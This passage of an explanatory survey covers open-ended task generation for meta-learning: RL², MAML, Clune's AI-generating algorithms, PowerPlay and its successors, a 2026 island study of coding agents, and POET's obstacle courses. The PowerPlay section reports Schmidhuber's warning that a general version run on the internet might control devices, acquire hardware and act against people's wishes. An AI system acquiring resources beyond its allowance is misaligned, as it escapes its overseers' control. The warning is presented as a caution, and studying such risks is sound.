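# Open-ended generation of learning tasks for meta-learning: PowerPlay, POET, generative teaching networks and their successors

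## What does it mean to generate learning tasks, and why does meta-learning need them?

In meta-learning, a system trains on many problems so that it learns the next one faster. What it can learn depends on those problems, which researchers have mostly written by hand. In open-ended task generation, an algorithm instead keeps producing new problems that a learner can still learn from, with no fixed final goal. Methods range from PowerPlay (2011), which searches for new problems together with programs that solve them, to work from 2025 and 2026 in which pretrained models write the problems.

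### Tasks, environments and rewards

A *task* is a problem with a way to tell how well a learner solved it. For example, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a task, with the share of right answers as the score. Much of the work on generated tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. If an agent must find the exit of a maze, the maze is its *environment*, the setting in which it moves and makes observations. An environment and a reward together make a task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a similar maze task, with a randomly placed target instead of an exit. The agent received +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step, so a short route scored better than a long one.

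Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a time limit, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network. One attempt at the maze is an *episode*, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one maze. That policy may be little more than a memorised route, which would be useless in a different maze.

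A *task distribution* is the set of tasks used for training, together with the probability of drawing each one. An example is the set of all five-by-five-cell mazes, each equally likely. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note that the tasks in a distribution commonly share states and actions and differ only in rewards, dynamics or starting states.

### Two ways of learning to learn

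Meta-learning runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the learner improves at a single task through experience of it, which is called *adaptation*. The outer loop runs across many tasks and changes the learner so that it adapts better.

Duan and colleagues implemented the inner loop in the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries that state from one time step to the next. At every step the network received the current image, its own last action, the last reward and a signal for whether the episode had ended. The agent played two episodes in the same maze, and its internal state carried over from the first to the second, then was reset when a new maze began. The weights stayed fixed within a maze, so the agent could store what it learned about that maze only in its internal state. The outer loop was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusted the weights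 to raise the total reward over both episodes. This favored agents that explored efficiently in the first episode, remembered where the target was, and went straight there in the second.

The agent learned to do this fairly well. It trained on 1,000 random 5×5 mazes and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second route was no longer than the first. The next three episodes brought no further improvement, with averages between 42.6 and 43.9 steps, and the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again.

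Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used the outer loop to find good starting weights. Their method, MAML, keeps an ordinary learning rule in the inner loop, namely gradient descent, which nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In the maze case it works like this:

1. Draw a batch of mazes from the task distribution.
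2. In each maze *i*, play a few episodes with the shared starting weights θ and take one gradient step: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). Here Lᵢ is the loss in that maze (minus the expected return) and α is the step size.
3. Play again in each maze with the adapted weights θᵢ′.
4. Change the starting weights so that the loss *after* adaptation falls: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′), where β is the outer step size.

The last step takes a gradient through a gradient, which requires extra computation. The resulting weights may do badly in any given maze at first, but they improve a great deal after a step or two of practice.

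The recurrent agent can adapt in the middle of an episode, whereas MAML needs whole episodes to learn from. But as Beck and colleagues point out, MAML's inner loop is a general learning rule that can, under certain conditions, make progress on tasks unlike those in training. The recurrent network has only the procedure it learned from its training mazes. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe how large systems have since moved from recurrent networks to Transformers, which look back over a stored history. These systems still depend on their training tasks.

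### How the task distribution limits the learner

The outer loop maximises an average over the task distribution, so it produces a learner suited to those tasks in particular. For example, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that searches with fixed probabilities until it finds the goal, then returns there in every later episode. If it checks a given place with probability ρ per episode, it needs 1/ρ episodes on average to find a goal hidden there. The average search time over all tasks is shortest when the probability of checking each place is proportional to the square root of the probability that the goal is there, so the best way to search depends on the task distribution.

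Now suppose the exit is always at one of two dead ends, A or B, and that in the training mazes it is at A four times out of five. The best learner of this type checks A twice as often as B (√0.8 to √0.2 is 2 to 1) and finds the exit after 1.8 episodes on average. A learner that checks both equally needs 2. If the new mazes reverse the pattern, the first learner needs 2.7 episodes and the second still needs 2. Gupta and colleagues prove that uniform search has the lowest worst-case regret, meaning the smallest shortfall against the best possible learner, when nobody knows where the goals will be. That is a reason to train on varied tasks, though a learner that searches uniformly is slower than one that exploits a pattern when the pattern holds.

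The maze experiment shows the same limit. Duan and colleagues moved their agent from mazes of five by five cells to mazes of nine by nine, with the same kind of walls, actions and reward. The agent still found the target in 97.1% of first episodes, but the share of mazes in which its second route was no longer than its first dropped from 91.7% to 71.4%. So the agent could still navigate the larger mazes but was worse at learning them.

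Gupta and colleagues call writing a broader set of tasks by hand tedious and note that it takes a lot of human supervision, so that meta-reinforcement learning in effect moves the design burden from the algorithm to the tasks. The learner also needs the tasks in a workable order, which depends on what it can already do. Generating tasks at random doesn't solve the problem either. Gupta and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. It suggests that a fully generic source of tasks would prepare a learner for no real task in particular. They instead keep the environment fixed and generate only new reward functions, so that every task shares the same physics. *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists this sort of structure, along with diversity, as something a task distribution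 should ideally have.

### Clune's case for generating the tasks

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, made task generation part of a larger research programme. He argued that most AI research looks for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assumes that somebody will eventually assemble them. He proposed instead "AI-generating algorithms" that would learn as much of the design as possible. The programme has three pillars: meta-learning network architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and generating effective learning environments.

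Clune pointed to the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed their systems by hand, then designed image features by hand and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from around 2012 trained whole systems on data, with better results. He also pointed to evolution, a simple process that produced general intelligence. Neither argument is conclusive. Evolution used more computation than anyone can match, and Clune is betting that researchers can find shortcuts. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first, but said he was highly uncertain.

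He considered the third pillar the least studied and probably the hardest. Hoppmann and Scholz still describe research on it as very sparse compared with the other two, although they see attention shifting towards it.

Clune distinguishes two ways of generating tasks. In the *target-task* approach, the researcher picks a final task and the algorithm generates training that helps the learner do well on it. To prepare an agent for a huge maze, for example, a generator might produce smaller mazes and keep those that raise the agent's score in the huge one. Clune expects this to work when the target is not too far from what the learner can already do. When the target is distant, the score no longer shows which steps help. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would fail because every bacterium scores zero. A score can also reward steps that lead to a dead end. The microwave oven came out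 of radar research, which a programme that rewarded faster cooking devices would not have funded.

The *open-ended* approach has no final task. The algorithm keeps adding new challenges along with learners that can meet them, in the hope that great abilities turn up among the solutions. This approach gives up control. Clune himself asked how to tie the generated tasks to the real world, and he had no firm answer about what to reward the generator for.

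Self-play in a fixed game gives an agent new challenges because its opponent, a copy of itself, improves along with it. This method has produced very strong players of Go and the video game Dota. But Clune argues that only the opponent changes, while the board, rules and physics stay the same, so no amount of virtual football will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. Inventing new reward functions inside one environment, as Gupta and colleagues do, has the same problem, because the environment limits what the agent can learn.

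Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, turned this objection into a general claim about exploration. In reinforcement learning, exploration normally means trying unfamiliar actions within a given environment. This changes which experiences the agent has, and how often, but only within the range the simulator allows. A simulator with adjustable settings only postpones the problem, because learning levels off once the agent has mastered what the settings can express. Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploration has to extend across environments, with an outer process that keeps looking for new ones.

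Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that numbering every possible environment turns the whole collection into one enormous environment, so the number of environments doesn't matter. The important difference is whether the range of variation was fixed before training began. A fixed world would avoid the objection in practice if it were rich enough to keep an agent learning for a very long time, but how rich it would have to be is an empirical question.

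### The choices every generator makes

A *generator* is whatever produces the new tasks. It can be a rule that makes random changes, a neural network, a program search or a language model. Its designer must decide how to encode tasks, which candidates to keep, and how to train learners on the tasks.

The *environment encoding* is the description from which the computer builds an environment, and it limits which environments can appear. A generator that describes each maze as a list of wall positions can make every maze on the grid, but never a locked door. POET (2019), which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, originally described each course with a handful of numbers, such as the width of gaps. Program code can describe almost anything, but most random programs don't run, and most of those that run are pointless. A broader encoding can therefore describe more good tasks, but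 it also makes them harder to find.

Some test then has to select which candidates to keep. An agent has nothing left to learn from a maze it already solves perfectly, and it gets no reward to learn from in a maze it never escapes. Clune suggested rewarding an environment when agents make progress in it and when experience of earlier environments helps them learn it faster than they would from scratch. The second condition favours tasks that have something in common. Jiang and colleagues propose scoring a candidate by its learning potential, plus a bonus for differing from tasks already found, minus a penalty for distance from a set of example tasks that people care about. They use the formula to state the problem and do not give a working method for optimising it.

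What an agent learns depends as much on the training set-up as on the tasks. If each maze has its own agent, each agent can become a specialist in its maze. Training a single agent on all the mazes favours a policy that works in general. If that agent also gets several episodes per maze and a memory that lasts between episodes, training favours learning how to learn mazes.

### Three results that are easy to confuse

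These set-ups lead to different kinds of success, and papers on generated tasks report all of them.

*Solving one hard task* means that the learner succeeds at a task it could not learn through direct training, such as a huge maze that it could solve only after a series of smaller ones. The generated tasks serve as a *curriculum*, a selection and order of training tasks. Solving the huge maze can be a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the learner can solve other mazes. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that much of the field trains and tests policies on the same environment, and that these policies often fail after slight changes to it.

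*Zero-shot generalisation* is success on a task not seen in training, without further learning. The standard protocol for Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program, trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. Kirk and colleagues allow no training in the test environments and no data from them. They also warn against relying only on the gap between training and test scores, because an agent that acts at random in both has a gap of zero.

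Meta-learning aims to make learning new tasks faster, which shows up only as improvement with experience. In the small mazes, the agent succeeded on unseen tasks by reaching the target in 99.3% of first episodes, and the fall from 52.4 to 39.1 steps was adaptation. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since an agent with memory also gathers and uses information within its first episode. Even so, a first-episode score cannot show how much the agent would gain from a second.

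A claim of faster learning also needs a comparison with a learner that lacks the meta-training but gets the same amount of experience on the same new tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz divide "faster" into *adaptation speed*, the improvement per training step, and *sample efficiency*, the improvement per unit of data. They complain that many papers use "performance" to mean only the final score and leave readers to estimate the speed of learning from graphs, so nobody can quantify the difference between methods.

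## How does PowerPlay choose the next task to learn?

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system designed to keep producing its own tasks indefinitely. The system trains a single problem solver, such as a neural network, and maintains a growing list of the tasks the solver can do. It adds one task at a time, choosing the first one its search finds that the solver can't do yet but can learn without losing any earlier skill.

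### How the loop works

Every task consists of an identifier that the solver reads as input and a procedure that decides whether the solver succeeded. In a maze, a task might be to reach a certain cell from the entrance within 20 steps.

To find the next task, a search algorithm runs through candidate programs. Each program gets a limited amount of time for three jobs:

1. *Task invention.* The program writes down a new task.
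2. *Solver modification.* It makes a changed copy of the solver, for example by altering a few weights.
3. *Correctness demonstration.* It shows that the old solver fails the new task, and that the changed solver succeeds at the new task and at every earlier one.

If the demonstration succeeds, the system replaces the old solver with the changed one, adds the task to the list, and begins the search again. Otherwise it undoes the changes and tries another program. For example, if the solver can already reach twelve cells in the maze, a change that lets it reach a thirteenth is acceptable only if the solver can still reach the other twelve.

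This test excludes tasks that are too easy, because the old solver must fail them, and tasks that are too hard, because a changed solver must succeed within the time limit. In the most general version, the candidate program would prove all this mathematically. A simpler method is to rerun the changed solver on the old tasks.

### Why search for a task and a solver together?

Schmidhuber argues that searching for pairs of tasks and solvers can be much faster than searching for solvers alone, even though there are many more pairs, because the search is free to pick an easy task. Suppose a researcher wants a solver that reaches the far exit of the maze, and this takes thirty particular weight changes. A search for solvers alone may have to find all thirty before it succeeds at anything. A search for pairs can succeed after one change if that change takes the agent to any cell it couldn't reach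 before, because the search can make that cell the goal.

Schmidhuber describes one version that works in this order. The changed solver runs until it stops with an output that no earlier solution produced, and that output becomes the goal of the new task. He compares this to the claim that scientists often invent problems to suit their methods. The comparison points to a weakness, since the system gains its speed by avoiding hard tasks.

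A new task can also be an old task with a tighter limit. Schmidhuber makes limits on running time and solver size part of a task's definition, so if the solver reaches a cell in 20 steps, reaching it in 15 is a different task, which the old solver fails. The improvement must exceed a minimum size, which prevents an endless series of tiny gains. The search either adds a skill or performs an old one in less time or with a smaller solver, depending on which it finds first. Schmidhuber expects the two to have opposite effects on generalisation. A smaller solver has to use the same code for several tasks, which tends to help it generalise, whereas each new skill is by definition one that the solver's current generalisation doesn't cover.

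### The search order

"Easiest" has a precise meaning here, which combines the length of a program with its running time. Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, wrote candidate programs as strings of bits and ran the search in phases. In phase *m*, a program of *L* bits runs for at most 2^(*m*−*L*) steps:

| Program length | Phase 10 | Phase 11 | Phase 12 |
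|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 512 steps | 1,024 steps | 2,048 steps |
| 5 bits | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
| 8 bits | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| 10 bits | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |

Each extra bit in a program's length halves the time it is allowed, and each new phase doubles that time. A 1-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 11, while a 5-bit program that needs 100 steps and an 8-bit program that needs 10 both succeed in phase 12. So a task that takes a long time to learn can come first if its description is short. The steps also include the checks on old tasks, which favors tasks that disturb few old skills.

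In the first of the 2012 experiments, a program that starts with 0 instructs the system to simplify the solver, and one that starts with 1 describes a new task. Half of all bit strings of any length start with 0, so about half of the search time goes to simplification.

If the best program has probability *P* and needs *f* steps, a search of this kind is guaranteed to take at most a constant multiple of *f*/*P* steps. But a 30-bit program has a probability of about one in a billion, so the guarantee is of little practical use unless good programs are short. Schmidhuber therefore lets new programs read and edit earlier ones, and lets the system raise the probability of programs that have worked. In *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012), he notes that each doubling of a program's probability roughly halves the time needed to find it. If later tasks resemble earlier ones, the system should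 learn faster over time, which is the aim of meta-learning.

### The 2012 experiments

Srivastava and colleagues' first solver was a small neural network that labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. For each new task, the search picked a point and set its target label to the opposite of the network's current one. The network had to learn the new label while still labelling all the earlier points correctly. Simplifying the network meant shrinking its weights.

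Early on, the boundary between the two labels became a straight line, because simplification favoured it. It began to bend after a few tasks and bent further as tasks accumulated. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a developmental stage, in which the network moves on from simple functions once it has exhausted them. However, the labels follow no rule, since each one just reverses the network's current answer. The network ends up with a complicated boundary that fits its own list of exceptions, and there are no correct answers outside that list to judge it by.

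The second solver was a recurrent network that moved a simulated eye over a photograph of Lugano, Switzerland. The eye covered 81 by 81 pixels, sharply at the centre and coarsely towards the edges. The network chose the direction and size of each movement, and stopped computing when its *halt neuron* became active. Each candidate task was a set of numbers that the network received as constant input, and it counted as new only if the network didn't already halt on it. For a new task, the search altered a few weights at random and checked whether the network now halted. If it did, the final state of three designated neurons became the correct answer for that input, which the network had to reproduce from then on.

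In 8 hours on a standard PC, the network learned 67 new action sequences of up to 27 steps. The other 273 of its 340 tasks, about four-fifths, were simplifications, in which it learned to do earlier tasks more efficiently. Over the run, it tended to use fewer connections and fewer interactions with the photograph for the tasks it already knew.

Neither experiment tested whether training on self-made tasks helped with outside tasks. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future work the hypothesis that a system will learn a user's tasks faster after running PowerPlay for a while. The network kept its old skills over hours of training, but nobody compared it with one that had not trained on the self-made tasks.

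### The cost of checking old tasks

With 100 learned tasks, a naive system would have to run up to 100 old tests for every promising change, and the number would keep growing. Schmidhuber's main solution is to keep a list, for each connection in the network, of the tasks that depend on it. After a change, the system re-tests only the tasks listed for the changed connections. The halt neuron helps because a network that stops early may never use most of its connections. Since checking takes up search time, the search favours changes that affect few old tasks.

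The eye experiment gives this some support. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 for a task. Learning a new skill changed only 2.9 connections on average, although the search tried changing up to fifteen at once. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that search time need not grow in proportion to the number of tasks. But if a typical task uses more than half of the connections, the average connection serves more than half of the tasks. About 110 connections leading from the inputs served every skill, so changing one of those would mean re-testing them all. The savings depend on the search finding connections that few tasks use, which is plausible for the dozens of skills in this experiment but untested for thousands.

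A stricter form of modularity freezes every part the solver has already used and only adds new parts, so the old tasks stay solved automatically. In the simplest version, though, each task gets its own piece of program, and Schmidhuber notes that nothing then carries over directly from one task to the next. POET, covered in the next section, gives each environment its own agent.

Schmidhuber also proposes softer acceptance rules. One compares totals that include the solver's size and its running time on all tasks, counting an unsolved task as the maximum time. If that maximum is 50 steps, a change that solves a new task in 10 steps saves 40, so it can be accepted even if it slows the old tasks by 30 steps in total. The solver may then forget a skill if the gains elsewhere are large enough. Another rule only requires the probability of forgetting to stay below a threshold. These rules make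 the search easier, but they weaken the guarantee against forgetting, which was PowerPlay's main advantage over earlier curious systems.

The guarantee is also narrower in unpredictable environments. The system can't rerun an old task if the world may have changed since, so it replays the recorded observations and checks that the solver still produces the same actions. This preserves the old behaviour, but that behaviour may no longer reach the goal. Schmidhuber therefore treats the same goal in a changed environment as a new task.

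### When the easiest task is a trivial one

A search for the easiest new task could keep finding trivial ones, for example by giving each task an unused part of the solver and never building on earlier ones. Schmidhuber argues that storage eventually runs out, which forces the solver to use the same code for several tasks, and that well before then, a task that reuses existing code will often be quicker to find than one that needs new code. He expects easy tasks to run out soon on a neural network, because the network generalises and can already do many of them before the search reaches them.

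These are predictions that Schmidhuber says experiments have to test. The eye experiment isn't reassuring, since the network could pass a new task merely by halting, in whatever state it reached. Limited storage makes the solver more compact, but it doesn't make the tasks resemble anything people care about. In its most general form, PowerPlay draws on all computable tasks, which is close to the fully generic source of tasks that Gupta and colleagues warn against in their "no free lunch" argument. The preference for short, fast programs adds some structure, but that structure comes from the programming language and the solver.

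Schmidhuber also acknowledges that PowerPlay is greedy, so it may give up large long-term gains for small immediate ones. He says that people will be able to design outside tasks that the self-made ones don't help with, and that the self-made ones may even slow the search for a solution. He suggests inserting outside tasks at regular intervals to push the system in a useful direction.

He ends by advising against running a general version in an uncontrolled setting, such as a network of computers on the internet, where it might control physical devices or acquire more hardware. Its behaviour would be hard to predict and could conflict with what people want, and its curiosity could also damage the system itself. This warning concerns a version with few restrictions on its tasks and programs, which is very different from a small network that processes a photograph.

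### Later work from the same group

*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) proposes a simpler and less strict version of PowerPlay. A copy of the network learns a new task by slow trial and error and may forget old skills. The original network then learns by ordinary gradient descent from recordings of the copy's new skill and its own old ones, without further contact with the environment. This replaces the formal check with rehearsal, and Schmidhuber concedes that limited retraining can't be expected to preserve everything perfectly.

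The proposal also includes a simple way to order a fixed set of tasks. The system spends the same time on each task, sets aside those it can't solve, and returns to them after it has learned others. If it solves none, it doubles the time per task. This is much easier to implement than PowerPlay, but it doesn't invent new tasks. The proposal contains no experiments.

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) returned to having the system invent its own tasks but changed the selection rule. One network, the controller, designs an experiment with a yes-or-no result and encodes it as the weights of another small network. A third network predicts the result before the experiment runs. The controller's reward increases with the prediction error, and it loses a little reward for every time step. This favors short experiments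 with surprising results, whereas PowerPlay takes the first task that passes its test.

Herrmann and colleagues tried this in a simulated force field, where an agent had to push its way to a goal. Over 30 runs with different seeds, the controller's experiments reached the goal more often per interaction than random experiments did. Its experiments were also shorter, averaging 22.9 steps compared with 50 for the random ones, but length doesn't explain the difference, because random experiments of about 20 steps did no better than the longer ones. Without the reward for surprise, the agent usually never reached the goal. Over time, the controller used up the short experiments with surprising results, so its experiments grew longer, and the predictor got better at predicting their results.

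This result comes closer to an outside goal than the 2012 experiments did, because the controller's training signal didn't include the goal's location. However, it measures exploration, not how quickly the agent learns a new task. Herrmann and colleagues also doubt that generating weights directly will work well for large networks.

PowerPlay finds out whether a task is learnable by trying to learn it, so it uses computation on every failed attempt. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that a self-improving system needs to predict progress before it spends the effort, and they call generating suitable tasks an open problem. They treat learning as compression, so a learner makes progress when it finds a shorter description of its data. Under two standard assumptions about what data the world contains, they prove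 that the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each additional bit of model complexity explored since the last one. After ten bits without progress, the chance is around one in a thousand, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Under a third assumption, which penalises slow programs, the chance is close to zero from the start.

To test whether this holds at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs on three very simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The average remaining progress again fell as the time since the last progress grew. They advise favouring tasks on which the learner has improved recently. In their theory the size of the last improvement hardly matters, although many existing methods rely on it. They did not train a learner on tasks chosen this way, and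 they suspect that the whole history of progress matters in highly structured domains.

### A test of free exploration in 2026

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, explain that earlier self-improving systems were hard to scale because they had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw weights. Language models narrow the search because they can make changes in ordinary language. Papers by other groups working with such models still cite PowerPlay, including *Absolute Zero* (2025), on models that set their own tasks, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), on self-improving agents.

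Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested a hypothesis close to the one the 2012 experiments left open. They placed thirteen copies of an AI coding agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with hills, cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned goal, only a description of themselves as curious and easily bored. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and the agents' working context but kept the agents' written notes. Over thirty hours, the agents climbed hills, built towers, invented sports and ran experiments on the island's physics.

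Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time, and compared them with agents that had no experience of the island. The experienced agents generally did better. Deleting the notes on a technique worsened performance on the task that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved it, so the benefit came from what the agents had written down.

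This is evidence of help with outside tasks, which Srivastava and colleagues lacked, but it comes from a very different system. The agents started with the knowledge in a large pretrained model, their weights never changed, and no test ensured that each new activity went beyond their existing skills. One agent spent its last fifteen hours laying out a different pattern on the ground every hour, which resembles the run of easy novelties that PowerPlay risks producing. Another never recorded the trick of jumping while moving and never got onto a raised platform. The comparison shows that thirty hours of free exploration are better than none, but it doesn't test whether they are better than thirty hours of well-chosen tasks.

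## How does POET invent obstacle courses and train walkers to cross them?

PowerPlay trains a single solver, so it has to keep checking that new skills haven't damaged old ones. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced the POET algorithm, which avoids this problem by giving every environment its own agent. They tested it on simulated two-legged walkers. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. POET then keeps making new obstacle courses, trains a walker on each one, and regularly tries every walker on the other courses.

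### Stepping stones

POET builds on work in evolutionary computation on *stepping stones*, the intermediate solutions that lead to a good one without necessarily resembling it. A search that rewards only progress towards its goal tends to discard them. Clune's example is radar, which was a stepping stone to the microwave oven. To avoid this problem, *novelty search* ignores the goal and selects solutions whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier ones. *Quality diversity* algorithms maintain many niches, improve the best solution in each, and regularly test whether a solution from one niche outperforms the best in another. Wang and colleagues cite one such algorithm that evolved pictures an image classifier would recognise as particular objects. A convincing picture of one object often evolved from pictures of seemingly unrelated ones.

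Both approaches leave the problem fixed. *Minimal criterion coevolution*, which Brant and Stanley proposed in 2017, evolves problems and solutions together. In their experiment, a maze could reproduce if at least one solver got through it, and a solver could reproduce if it got through at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, and the solvers kept up. But the algorithm did nothing to improve a solver that had already passed, and it rejected any maze that no current solver could solve, even if one of them could have learned it with a little practice. POET keeps such a problem if an agent already does well enough on it to suggest that the agent can learn the rest, and then trains that agent.

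### The walker and its courses

The walker has a hull on two legs, with motors at the hips and knees controlled by a neural network. The network receives ten distance readings of the terrain and fourteen measurements of the body's position and movement. It has fewer than 3,000 weights and no memory of earlier moments. At each time step, the walker scores 130 times the distance it moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting its hull and using its motors. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. Otherwise, the attempt lasts until the walker reaches the end of the course or 2,000 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230, which requires a reasonably efficient gait.

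The environment encoding is a list of up to eight numbers. Stump height, gap width and step height each take two numbers, a minimum and a maximum, and POET draws the size of each obstacle at random from that range. The number of steps and the roughness of the ground take one number each. POET also stores the random seed with the list, so it can rebuild exactly the same course.

| Setting | First value | Change per mutation | Upper limit | Threshold for "challenging" | Standard hard course |
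|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | none | not given |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 | none | not given |

The last column describes the "Hardcore" version of the same walking problem in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. That version also has steps, but Wang and colleagues give no values for them. A course is *challenging* if it passes one of the three thresholds, *very challenging* if it passes two, and *extremely challenging* if it passes all three. For stumps and gaps, the threshold applies to the top of the range.

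### How POET makes and selects courses

POET keeps a list of courses, each paired with a walker. The 2019 runs had up to 20 pairs at a time. At regular intervals, POET looks for courses whose walkers score 200 or more, which usually means the walker can reach the end. It picks parents from these courses at random, changes some of the numbers that define them, and gives each child course a new random seed. It makes up to 512 children.

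Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's walker, and POET keeps the child only if that copy scores between 50 and 300 on it. Suppose a walker scores 215 on a course with gaps up to 4.0 wide. On a child with gaps up to 4.4 it scores 160, so POET keeps the child. On a child that also has high stumps it scores 20, which suggests that it would learn little there, so POET drops the child. POET also drops a child on which the walker scores 310, because the course is too easy. A score of 230 counts as solving a course, so POET can keep a child that the walker already solves if the score is no higher than 300.

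POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's numbers and those of the five nearest courses among all that the run has ever admitted. Starting with the most novel child, it tests all the current walkers on that course and pairs the course with the best one. It then repeats the 50-to-300 test, because the course may be too easy for a walker from elsewhere. POET admits a limited number of children each time. If the list grows too long, it retires the oldest courses along with their walkers.

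### Evolution strategies

POET trains the walkers with *evolution strategies*, a method that needs only the total score of each attempt. One training step works like this:

1. Make *n* = 512 copies of the walker's weights θ and add random noise to each, so that copy *i* has the weights θ + σεᵢ. The entries of εᵢ come from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Let every copy attempt the course, and record its score E(θ + σεᵢ).
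3. Move the weights in the direction of the noise that produced high scores:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(*n*σ)) · Σᵢ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here α is the learning rate, and the expression after it estimates the gradient of the average score of the noisy copies. The implementation first replaces the scores with their ranks, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. For example, with a single weight, two copies, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, suppose the copy with ε = +1 scores 140 and the copy with ε = −1 scores 100. Their ranks become +0.5 and −0.5. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, so the weight rises by 0.01 × 1/(2 × 0.1) × 1 = 0.05. In POET, a standard optimiser called Adam then adjusts the size of this step for each weight.

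The noise shrinks during training. When a walker arrives on a new course, POET resets the noise to its original size so the walker can try larger changes again. The 512 attempts are independent, so they can run on many processors at once. Wang and colleagues note that any other reinforcement-learning algorithm could replace evolution strategies.

### Transfer between courses

A walker can get stuck with a poor gait that no small change improves. To deal with this, POET regularly tests the walkers from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after a single training step on that course. With 20 courses, that makes 38 candidates for each one. If the best candidate beats the course's current walker, a copy of it replaces that walker, while the original stays on its own course.

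Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a transfer from a harder course improved walking on an easier one. On flat ground, a walker had learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET produced a child course with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker started to train there. It often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, the standing walker beat the kneeling one on the original flat course and replaced it there. With further training on flat ground, it reached a score of 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it reached only 309 and never stood up. A curriculum that moved only from easy to hard courses could not have brought the standing walker back to flat ground.

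### What the 2019 runs achieved

In the main experiment, POET ran three times for up to 25,200 iterations each, on courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. In every run, POET created and solved challenging, very challenging and extremely challenging courses. These took an average of 638, 1,180 and 2,178 iterations to solve, respectively, counting from the creation of each course.

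To test whether walkers could learn POET's courses without POET, Wang and colleagues took five courses that it had solved, most of them with a single kind of obstacle, and trained new walkers directly on each. They ran evolution strategies five times per course, for up to 16,000 training steps each time. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of a dangerous obstacle, since falling lowers the score more than standing still. One put a foot down to the bottom of a wide gap and balanced there until the time ran out. Evolution strategies can cope with the standard hard course, so the method isn't simply too weak for this kind of problem.

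The second comparison trained new walkers on a curriculum that started on flat ground and moved gradually towards one of POET's courses. Each time the walker scored 200, the course changed, with each setting either staying the same or rising by one mutation step. Wang and colleagues made five attempts at each of 18 target courses. Each attempt got as many training steps as POET had used on that course and its ancestors. The curriculum often reached the challenging targets, but it fell well short of the very challenging ones and further short of the extremely challenging ones.

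Transfers were common, with walkers from other courses winning about half (49% to 54%) of the roughly 18,900 contests for a course in each run. Wang and colleagues then ran POET three more times without transfers, and none of these runs solved an extremely challenging course. They also drew 3,000 courses at random, 1,000 from each level, and measured how close each was to the nearest course a run had solved. The runs with transfers covered the space of courses significantly better.

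### Enhanced POET

The 2019 encoding could only describe a few kinds of obstacle of limited size, so POET was bound to run out of new courses. Its measure of novelty was similarly limited because it compared the same hand-picked numbers. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced both in *Enhanced POET*.

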